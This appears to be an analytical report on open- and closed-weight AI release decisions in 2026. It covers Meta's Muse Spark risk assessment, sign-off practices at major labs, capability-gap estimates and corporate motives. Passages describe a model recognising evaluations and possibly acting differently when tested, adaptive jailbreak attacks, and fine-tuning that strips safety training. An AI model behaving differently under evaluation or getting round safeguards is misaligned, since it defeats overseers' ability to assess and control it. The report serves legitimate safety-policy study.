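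Another explanation for why these companies release weights is that their models trail the best ones. Few customers will pay top prices for the second-best model, but they may choose it if they can download and alter it. If this were the only reason, companies would close their models as they caught up. Alibaba has partly done so. It published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but offered the bigger Qwen3-Max that September, and Qwen 3.6 Plus the following spring, only through an API. Moonshot has not closed its models, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the leading closed models when its weights came out. Companies that trail the leaders also don't always release weights. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, although it scored slightly below the best models.

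Some developers describe openness as a matter of principle. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source more a cultural than a commercial act, and said that closed models gave only a temporary advantage. He also said that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. Sutskever had written something similar about recruitment in 2016. Principle and self-interest both favoured openness for DeepSeek, so its behaviour can't show which mattered more.

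The last explanation is state policy. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing wants the world to adopt Chinese AI and therefore favours models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export. China's leader, Xi Jinping, did call for openness and sharing in a speech in July 2026, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that his next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable. A key Chinese regulation on generative AI also gives development and security equal weight, and Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. Policy analysts had already warned that the rules might soon change, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026).

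Xi's speech came eighteen months after DeepSeek published R1, so it endorsed what companies were already doing. A national policy also can't explain why Alibaba publishes one model and sells the next. Companies need the government's tolerance to publish models, and it could end, but commercial motives better explain why release choices differ between companies and between one company's models.

### One model in two versions

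Closed developers can also vary access without changing the underlying model. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic had earlier released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

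Vetting customers lets Anthropic consider who is asking when it decides whether a model should help with a request that could be harmless or dangerous. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find holes in the same software, in nearly the same words. A model that treats both requests the same way either denies the hospital help or gives it to the criminal too.

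OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from weaker models to stronger ones, and the strongest was available to everyone after nine months. Anthropic instead offers Fable and Mythos to different groups of customers, and the restriction on Mythos has no built-in end. That restriction also depends on Anthropic keeping the weights private, because a downloaded copy of Fable without its safeguards would be close to Mythos.

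One model therefore has two levels of residual risk. Fable's risk depends on how well its safeguards withstand determined users, while Mythos's depends more on whether Anthropic chooses its customers well and whether those customers keep their accounts secure.

### Who publishes what in late 2026, and how far behind it is

Closed models still lead open ones. On September 1, 2026, they held the top four places on a widely used index of model ability, followed by four open models, Mozilla reports. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but American companies have begun to invest more in open models. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on December 1. Nvidia is developing an open-weight model to compete with the Chinese ones. It is licensing technology from the start-up Poolside for $6 billion and hiring over 100 of its engineers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia’s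 $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure* (Tao, 2026).

Raschka measures the time gap between open and closed models by finding the first day a public closed model matched an open model's score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

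Others have used different tests. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the group's latest estimate for hacking and computer defence. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) covers a UK government institute's study of the same skills. Hugging Face published its own comparison in December, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

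| Source | Date | What the test covered | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| Semafor | August 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
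| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| 凤凰网 | December 2026 | Combined ranking | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall ability | about 3 months |

Most estimates put open models three to five months behind closed ones in overall ability, with little sign that the gap is steadily shrinking. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

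Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single figure for the gap hides which abilities the models have. On some tasks there is no gap. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of web-page design. GLM-5.2's list price is $4.40 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $50 for Fable.

Open-weight models are further behind the leading models in cybersecurity, which gives defenders some warning of what anyone will soon be able to download. But a model half a year behind can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

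## How is a model's risk assessed before release, and who signs off?

A large developer usually has a safety framework, its published rules on dangerous abilities, which staff follow in four steps before a release. They describe the attacks they fear, test whether the model would help an attacker, add safeguards, and judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Meta followed these steps with Muse Spark, the closed model it put into its Meta AI chatbot in April 2026. It judged the model "high risk" without safeguards, concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and released the model with them.

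### How Meta reached a "high risk" finding

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. For each danger, Meta's framework lists threat scenarios. In one, a small group with low or moderate skill learns enough to carry out complex chemical or biological work. In another, a well-funded group of experts obtains a high-impact chemical or biological agent and scales up production. Meta rates a model "high risk" if its release could substantially contribute to any scenario that ends in catastrophe.

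The testers began with scientific knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus experiments. Muse Spark scored 49.7%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (49.5%), slightly above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9%) and well above the open-weight Kimi K2.5 (41.6%). On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, Muse Spark scored 55.7%, behind GPT-5.4 (63.0%) and Gemini (64.3%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused too many of these questions for Meta to score it.

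Tests like these can't settle the matter, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker need many of the same skills. Meta therefore worked with Faculty, a British AI company, on 44 tasks about bottlenecks, the steps at which a real attacker would probably get stuck. It used a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which had not been trained to refuse requests. The tasks were too sensitive to send to rivals' servers, so Meta compared Muse Spark only with three open-weight models, which it calls A, B and C. The table shows the number of tasks on which each model earned at least half the available points. Model C's totals are smaller because Meta dropped tasks that the model refused.

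| Type of task | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

A separate group of consultants reviewed some of Muse Spark's answers and agreed that, without safeguards, the model could make an attack easier. Meta concluded that it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one or more of the scenarios, and rated it "high risk" for chemical and biological harm.

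The other two dangers were rated "moderate or lower". Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in a test called Cybench, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is approximate because Meta took Claude's score from Anthropic, which had used 37 of the 40 challenges. Muse Spark also completed none of ten longer attacks involving several computers.

The loss-of-control result is harder to interpret because a model may behave well when it recognises a test and differently in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities. It also conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone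 cannot rule this out.

### From "high risk" to "moderate or lower"

Meta's framework allowed a release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "moderate or lower". The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to deter persistent misuse and look for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time.

It published figures only for the refusals. On BioTIER, a set of 501 dangerous biology prompts, Meta AI refused 98.0%, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 74.7% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The differences were larger on virology questions that biosecurity specialists think a model should decline. Meta AI refused 86.7% of them and Claude 47.6%, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each refused less than 10%. When the testers disguised the BioTIER prompts with five standard tricks, Meta AI still refused at least 92% of them with each trick.

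These results are good, but they come from tests against attackers who never change their approach. In a separate test on other prohibited content, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns of conversation succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude. Meta lists testing its chemical and biological refusals against adaptive attacks as future work. It also keeps the details of its other safeguards secret so that attackers cannot plan around them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking them.

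Meta treated uncertainty differently before and after adding safeguards. Before, it rated the model "high risk" because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help an attacker. Afterwards, it did not have to rule out such help, and wrote that its refusal system was "likely to significantly reduce" the risk. Some change like this is unavoidable because nobody can prove that a safeguard is perfect. But the release depended on the later judgement, which has less public evidence to support it than the "high risk" finding.

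### Where judgement enters

Another careful team could have tested the same model and reached a different result, because much depends on the scope of the assessment. Meta left out the scenario in which experts use AI to develop a new biological agent, although it believed Muse Spark might pose similar risks in that scenario. It reasoned that people could use the model only through Meta's own products, with no API to connect it to specialist biology software. That reasoning is fair for a chatbot, but the finding doesn't cover a release through an API or as a download.

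Testers also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. Meta ran the 44 bottleneck tasks without internet access or other tools and describes the scores as a lower bound. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, likewise says that any single round of elicitation may understate a model's abilities, because users may later find better methods. Weak elicitation had little effect on Meta's biological finding, because the model had already reached the highest category that mattered for release. It is more serious when a model falls just below a threshold, because a little more effort might have changed its category.

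Meta also chose the scoring thresholds, calling an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned half the points and "likely enabling" if it earned 70%. Muse Spark reached the lower threshold on eight biological tasks and the higher one on five. The experts who wrote the tasks had also listed critical failures, but Meta left these out of the scores because the experts disagreed about how to define them. Counting them could only have made the model look less dangerous. Meta acknowledges that specialists also disagree about which scores would indicate real help to an attacker.

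The same score can look alarming or ordinary depending on which model it is compared with. On the biological tasks, Muse Spark did slightly worse than Model A and twice as well as Model B. Meta says it relied mostly on Muse Spark's absolute performance, so the comparison probably mattered little here, but the assessments of some open-weight models depend entirely on such comparisons.

Companies also choose when to test. Results from an early version may not hold for the model that is released, but waiting for the final version leaves little time to fix problems. Meta tested Muse Spark at intervals during training. After preliminary tests but before the final assessment, it also gave early versions, with chemical and biological safeguards switched on, to a small share of its users. An assessment can go out of date after release. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report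 on its most capable models, or sooner if it has reason to think the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds.

### Who made the decision at Meta

Meta names its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the key decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk category, and says that they "oversee and conduct" risk management. They worked with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended with sign-off on the findings. Meta doesn't say whether any of those teams could have stopped the release.

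The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that built Muse Spark and employs most of the people who assessed it. Wang was therefore responsible for delivering the model and also helped decide whether it was too dangerous to release. Accountants' rules warn against this kind of self-review.

Having the head of development sign off on a model's risk assessment has practical advantages. They can order new safeguards or postpone a launch immediately, whereas someone who only advises can be ignored. They may also understand the model better than a compliance officer would. But postponing a launch conflicts with their main job, and wrongly calling a model safe may have no visible consequences for years, or ever.

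None of this shows that Meta's conclusion was wrong. Its staff did reach a "high risk" finding, which obliged the company to build and test safeguards. The conflict of interest matters more in the decision that those safeguards were good enough, because that decision allowed the launch.

### Sign-off at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews both reports, assesses the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, and recommends whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group has no veto. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decision.

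OpenAI's governance framework also requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Later reviewers can check this justification if they have access to it.

In November 2026 OpenAI described reviews that begin well before a public launch. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment, with a review before each move to the next. During research, models train without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

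The reviews draw on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries also use them, but OpenAI's safety cases are still some way from those industries' standard. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of ability brings unpredicted behaviour.

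Early reviews matter most for models that could do harm before anyone outside the company uses them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during the development of any model at that level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

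Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has traditionally given the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. In 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to that post, so Anthropic too has combined research leadership with responsibility for risk. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, added risk reports every three to six months. These cover the company's models collectively and explain how the models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to each other. Regular reports could reveal a danger that has built up over several launches that each looked acceptable on their own.

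Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version named three councils that might do this, two at Google DeepMind and one at its parent company, Google. Google's council is further from the development team than Meta's Chief AI Officer is, but it is still part of the company that will sell the model.

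A named officer is easier than a committee to hold responsible for a bad decision. A committee makes it harder for one person to decide out of ambition, but outsiders may never learn who objected. At all four companies, outsiders may test a model or comment on the evidence, but the company decides whether to release the model.

### Testing a model that anyone can alter

Meta could release Muse Spark, a "high risk" model, because it controlled the servers on which the safeguards ran. Its assessment didn't test malicious fine-tuning, since users had no access to the weights. The developer of an open-weight model can't rule out such fine-tuning, and has to judge the model largely by how it performs without safeguards. By Meta's findings, Muse Spark would have stayed near "high risk" if users could have downloaded it.

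OpenAI faced this problem before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues simulated a capable attacker. They fine-tuned one version of gpt-oss to perform as well as possible on biology tasks related to creating threats, using a web browser, and another to do the same on hacking challenges. They then compared both versions with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous ability.

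The altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" threshold in both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially exceed what they could already do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This design is much better than testing a model only as its developer ships it. OpenAI's researchers also had more computing power and expertise than most criminals, so few attackers in 2025 could have done better. But "worst case" means the worst that one team achieved in two subjects with 2025 methods. Under OpenAI's own rule about elicitation, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the weights will still be available when methods improve. The study also relied on OpenAI's earlier judgement about where to set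 its "High" threshold, so anyone who disagrees with that judgement will be less reassured that gpt-oss fell below o3.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, followed a similar approach with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model whose weights it published on July 15, 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, outside testing and a study that used fine-tuning to examine the model's worst-case abilities. The internal tests covered the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking, its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings, and its responses to harmful requests in text, images and sound across 17 languages.

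Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested for dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

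Thinking Machines Lab reported its findings on dangerous abilities in words rather than scores, so readers can't see how close the comparison was. But the general scores in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) make the conclusion plausible. On Terminal Bench, a test of programming and computer work, Inkling scored 63.8% and the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%, so an attacker who wanted a model for similar work could already download a stronger one.

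The evidence is weaker for audio, because the model card compares Inkling with Gemini on three audio tests but gives no audio score for any other open-weight model. Thinking Machines Lab did consider whether the model's ability to handle several kinds of input, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. It was right to consider this, because convenience can add risk as well as capability. However, the company did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge its answer.

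Inkling still occasionally complied with harmful requests presented as role-play or phrased indirectly, and Thinking Machines Lab recommends that businesses add their own filters to catch these. The filters will help an honest company with a public chatbot, but a malicious user will leave them out.

### When every release adds only a little

The Inkling decision rested on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds. This standard is reasonable because if criminals can already download a model with the same abilities, withholding another one protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits.

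The standard would have weakened the case for safeguards on Muse Spark. Model A, which was already available for download, matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three groups of tasks in the table. Meta kept to a fixed threshold and built the safeguards, though it could have argued that its model added little to the biological danger and needed few new precautions.

But because the baseline moves with every release, small increases compound. If the industry accepts any model that raises the existing risk by up to 10%, and every developer uses the full allowance, an initial risk *R* grows to *R* × 1.1ⁿ after *n* releases. After eight releases, the risk is 2.14 times its original level, even though every developer has followed the rule and can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

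Small increases are also hard to measure. Meta's biological set had 16 tasks, so one more success raises the score by about six percentage points. A slightly more dangerous model could easily get the same score as its predecessor. A finding of "no material difference" may therefore mean only that the test was too coarse to detect one, and small increases missed in successive models could add up to a large one.

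In June 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that runs several copies of the model on a problem and spends longer reasoning. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), testers focused on what was new and repeated only some of the earlier evaluations. They ran no new tests of multi-step hacking, on the grounds that the chat interface lacked the necessary tools and the earlier assessment had already accounted for those tools.

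The new version's virology score rose from 49.7% to 51.9%, and its score on finding errors in laboratory procedures from 87.3% to 93.7%. Its refusal rate on the dangerous BioTIER prompts fell from 98.0% to 95.4%, which more than doubled the share it did not refuse, from 2.0% to 4.6%. Meta kept both its ratings, "high risk" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. The changes are small, and Meta's conclusion may well be right. But a few more changes of this size would produce a considerably more capable model that refuses less often, so at some point the company has to compare the latest version with the first one.

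A fixed baseline prevents this drift. For one of its chemical and biological risk tiers, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But over time this comparison becomes a poorer guide to what withholding a model would achieve, because a model could now be judged too risky against the 2021 baseline and still be weaker than several models that anyone can download.

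The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI would have to make another marginal-risk judgement to check that condition, at a time when it wants to relax its own rules. One careless release could then lead other developers to lower their standards.

The gpt-oss study compared the altered model with the "High" threshold to measure its absolute danger, and with other open-weight models to measure what its release would add. If every developer published both comparisons, outsiders could see when a series of small increases in risk was approaching a dangerous level. They still could not stop the increase through any one company's sign-off, because each company decides only about its own model and can expect the others to keep releasing theirs.

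## Can safety reasons for a release choice be told apart from commercial ones?

Safety and commercial reasons can sometimes be told apart, but not by looking at the release choice alone. A company that keeps a model's weights private protects its API sales and also keeps the ability to filter requests and close accounts. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't confirm a company's claim that it acted for safety, because a company interested only in revenue would have done the same. Similarly, a company may publish weights because it believes wide access makes people safer, or because free models help it sell advertising or chips.

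A release choice is evidence of a company's motives only if safety and commercial motives would probably have led to different choices. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an observer expects 90% of safety-first companies to keep a certain model's weights private, and 90% of revenue-first companies to do the same. The observer then learns nothing about a company's priorities from seeing it keep the weights private. Now suppose the observer expects 50% of safety-first companies, but only 10% of revenue-first ones, to refuse to sell even API access to most customers. If a company refuses, the odds that it puts safety first become five times higher. The same rule applies to real companies, whose motives are mixed.

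### What would separate the two motives

A company's stated safety reason for a release choice is more believable if the choice loses it revenue than if the choice is profitable. But outsiders rarely know how much revenue a company gave up, and some apparent sacrifices benefit the company later, such as a delay that brings publicity.

The timing of a policy change can also help separate safety reasons from commercial ones. Safety is the more likely reason if the model's risk has changed but the market hasn't, and money is the more likely reason if only the market has changed. But risk and the market tend to change together, because a more capable model is usually both more dangerous and more valuable.

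Published evidence can help outsiders judge whether a company's safety reason for withholding a model is sound, but not whether it was the real reason. A company can prove that a model is dangerous and still withhold it for commercial reasons. If it publishes nothing that outsiders can check, they have to rely on its word, so its motive matters a great deal.

### Meta closes its best model

In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta could release its models openly because its business did not depend on selling access to them. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes him as writing that publishing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue". If that had still been true in 2026, closing a model would have gained Meta little and lost it the outside improvements it valued, so a closed release would have appeared to go against its commercial interests.

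By then Meta's business had changed. In June 2025 it spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as Chief AI Officer, according to *Life After Llama*. The next month Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). He wrote this eight months before Muse Spark came out, so Meta had begun to back away from openness well before it announced that model's test results. By July 2026 it was offering the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, through an API, so it also had sales to protect.

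Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Its shares rose 6% that day, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), though investors may have been responding more to the model's quality than to the decision to close it. Two months later, Alexandr Wang gave Bloomberg a safety reason for that decision, saying the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology (quoted in Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*).

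Meta's April assessment supports Wang on the facts, since it rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological harm without safeguards. But it doesn't establish that Meta kept the weights private for that reason. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep them private, and it reported no sacrifice that would help to tell the safety reasons from the commercial ones.

The later releases form a pattern.

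| Released | Model | Weights | Meta's best model at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2023 | Llama | published | yes |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | private | yes |
| August 10, 2026 | Muse Glimmer | published | no |
| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder | private | yes |
| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open | published | no |

Since April 2026 Meta has kept the weights of its best model private and published those of weaker ones. A company protecting its most valuable product would do this, and so would one that thought its most capable model was the most dangerous. The release of Muse Glimmer doesn't help distinguish these motives, because publishing it carried little safety risk and little commercial cost. The model has only 30 billion parameters, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates its chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower". Muse Spark Open is more informative because it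 belongs to the same line of models that Wang had called too risky to open.

### What changed before Muse Spark Open

In August, Meta announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). By the time it published them on October 15, it had released Muse Spark 1.3 and, on October 12, the much stronger Muse Wonder. Meta therefore gave up less of its commercial advantage by publishing version 1.2 in October than it would have in August.

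Meta also gave version 1.2 extra safety training so that it would resist misuse without the filters on Meta's own servers. Some observers thought this had damaged the model, because it scored below version 1.3. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks it more likely that the training lowered version 1.2's score on a general index of ability by only about one point.

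That safety training is weak protection against malicious fine-tuning, which Meta left out of its April assessment because users could not get the weights then. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that people can often undo such protections cheaply by fine-tuning. Meta also made fine-tuning easy. The release came with support for two standard methods, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Honest developers need these tools, but an assessor has to assume that other people will use them to remove the safety training.

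Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model met the release thresholds of the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, a different framework from the one Meta used in April. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement doesn't give the thresholds or Meta's rating of the model without safeguards, and it doesn't mention any test in which assessors fine-tuned the model for harmful uses.

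This is less than Meta had led readers to expect. In April Meta promised further reports if it deployed the model in substantially different contexts, and it postponed a full assessment of how much the model could help with new biological agents until a later deployment required one. Offering the model for download is a substantially different context from running it as a chatbot. OpenAI had also set a public precedent by publishing Wallace and colleagues' worst-case fine-tuning study on the day it released the gpt-oss weights.

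Meta could argue that the October release added little risk, since stronger open models were already available, at least for programming. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85 (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). But coding scores are weak evidence about biological risk, which was Wang's main concern. Meta could also have made the same argument in April, when its tests already included a comparable open model. If the argument persuaded Meta in October, Meta should explain why it didn't in April.

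One possible explanation is that Meta's leaders had become less worried about biological risks. In Meta's August 10 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and had rarely caused serious trouble. He called for humility about the risk and said that if harmful examples began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". That is reasonable for a hosted model, which Meta can change or withdraw, but after publishing a model's weights, Meta could adjust only its next release. Zuckerberg's case for worrying less also rested on history, not new tests.

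The same essay contains a commercial reason for the pattern in the table. Zuckerberg wrote that a lead of even two months over competitors was "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this will keep its newest model private and can more easily give away one it has surpassed. The licence also protects Meta's income, because large companies that sell Muse Spark Open as a hosted service need a separate agreement. Riley puts the revenue threshold at $20 million over 12 months, while Lambert puts it at $20 million a month.

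*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports Wang as saying that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance. Kitson contrasts Meta's approach with Zuckerberg's warnings about companies that keep their most powerful models secret. The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the "most dangerous scenario" in Zuckerberg's essay is a laboratory that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself, not one that offers them to the public without the weights.

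On balance, the October release fits the commercial explanation better. The value of keeping Muse Spark private fell between April and October, but Meta's announcement includes no comparable evidence that the danger fell. Detailed results from fine-tuning tests could change that judgement. Wang's explanation in June may still have been true, since Meta may have had both reasons all along and published the weights once the commercial reason no longer applied.

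### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

Anthropic keeps the weights of all its models private, and safety can't fully explain that policy. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but Anthropic hasn't released the weights of even its older, weaker models. A rule against publishing any weights may be easier to follow than a judgement about each model, but one would also expect such a rule from a company that sells access to its models.

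The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence of concern about safety, because Anthropic withheld something it could have sold. It announced the model on April 7, 2026, but did not release it commercially, and instead offered it for defensive use through Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selling access through an ordinary API would have kept the weights just as secret and brought in more customers.

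Anthropic's stated reason was that Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and that other models would soon be able to do the same. It wanted defenders to have a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chosen organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

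A sceptic could call all this marketing. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is a good way to advertise its power, and the programme also put Anthropic's best model in the hands of important potential customers. The danger may also have been less unusual than it sounded. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models. The security firm Aisle, which competes for the same customers, said its own AI system had done better than Mythos in several tests. The count of 10,000 vulnerabilities doesn't show how many of them defenders would have missed without Mythos.

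Later events support Anthropic's account of what the model could do. Less than five months after the announcement, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Anthropic ran the same tests on both models, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results. On a test of building complete attacks on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder test of taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous GLM model scored zero. So Mythos Preview could do something that Anthropic's earlier model could not, and the ability spread about as fast as Anthropic had predicted.

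The speed also limits what the restriction could achieve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A restricted release gives defenders roughly that long to find and fix flaws.

The main uncertainty is what the decision cost Anthropic, which hasn't said how much revenue it gave up and may have recovered some of it through publicity. Still, a company that wanted only attention could have announced the danger, added filters and started selling the model within weeks. Withholding the model from ordinary customers is therefore stronger evidence of a safety motive than closed weights alone, though Anthropic may also have welcomed the publicity.

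### The July letter and the interests behind it

The industry letter defending open-weight models had 25 signatories when it came out on July 24, 2026. The signatories, who include Microsoft, concede that altered versions of a published model are hard to trace, but they argue that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety.

Their main argument, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', has some merit. In his August essay, Zuckerberg noted that Hugging Face had relied on widely available open models to fix vulnerabilities after a security incident. Project Glasswing also suggests that strong models help defenders, but its members used a closed model, so defenders can benefit without published weights. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai replies that such programmes leave out small security teams and open-source developers. That is a fair objection to any list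 of trusted users, because a volunteer who maintains an important program may never get on it.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends partly on how quickly they can act. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. In his reply to the letter, published by Anthropic, Amodei argued that the gap could be much worse in biology. He said capable models might let people quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme. Amodei said that testing should decide the matter, but neither side offered tests that would settle it.

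The signatories also compare open models with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison holds only for honest users, who want the repaired version, because criminals can keep using the old one. The letter's point about concentration is stronger. If much of the economy depends on a few closed models, a breach or failure at one company affects everyone who relies on it, and outsiders may not notice the fault in time.

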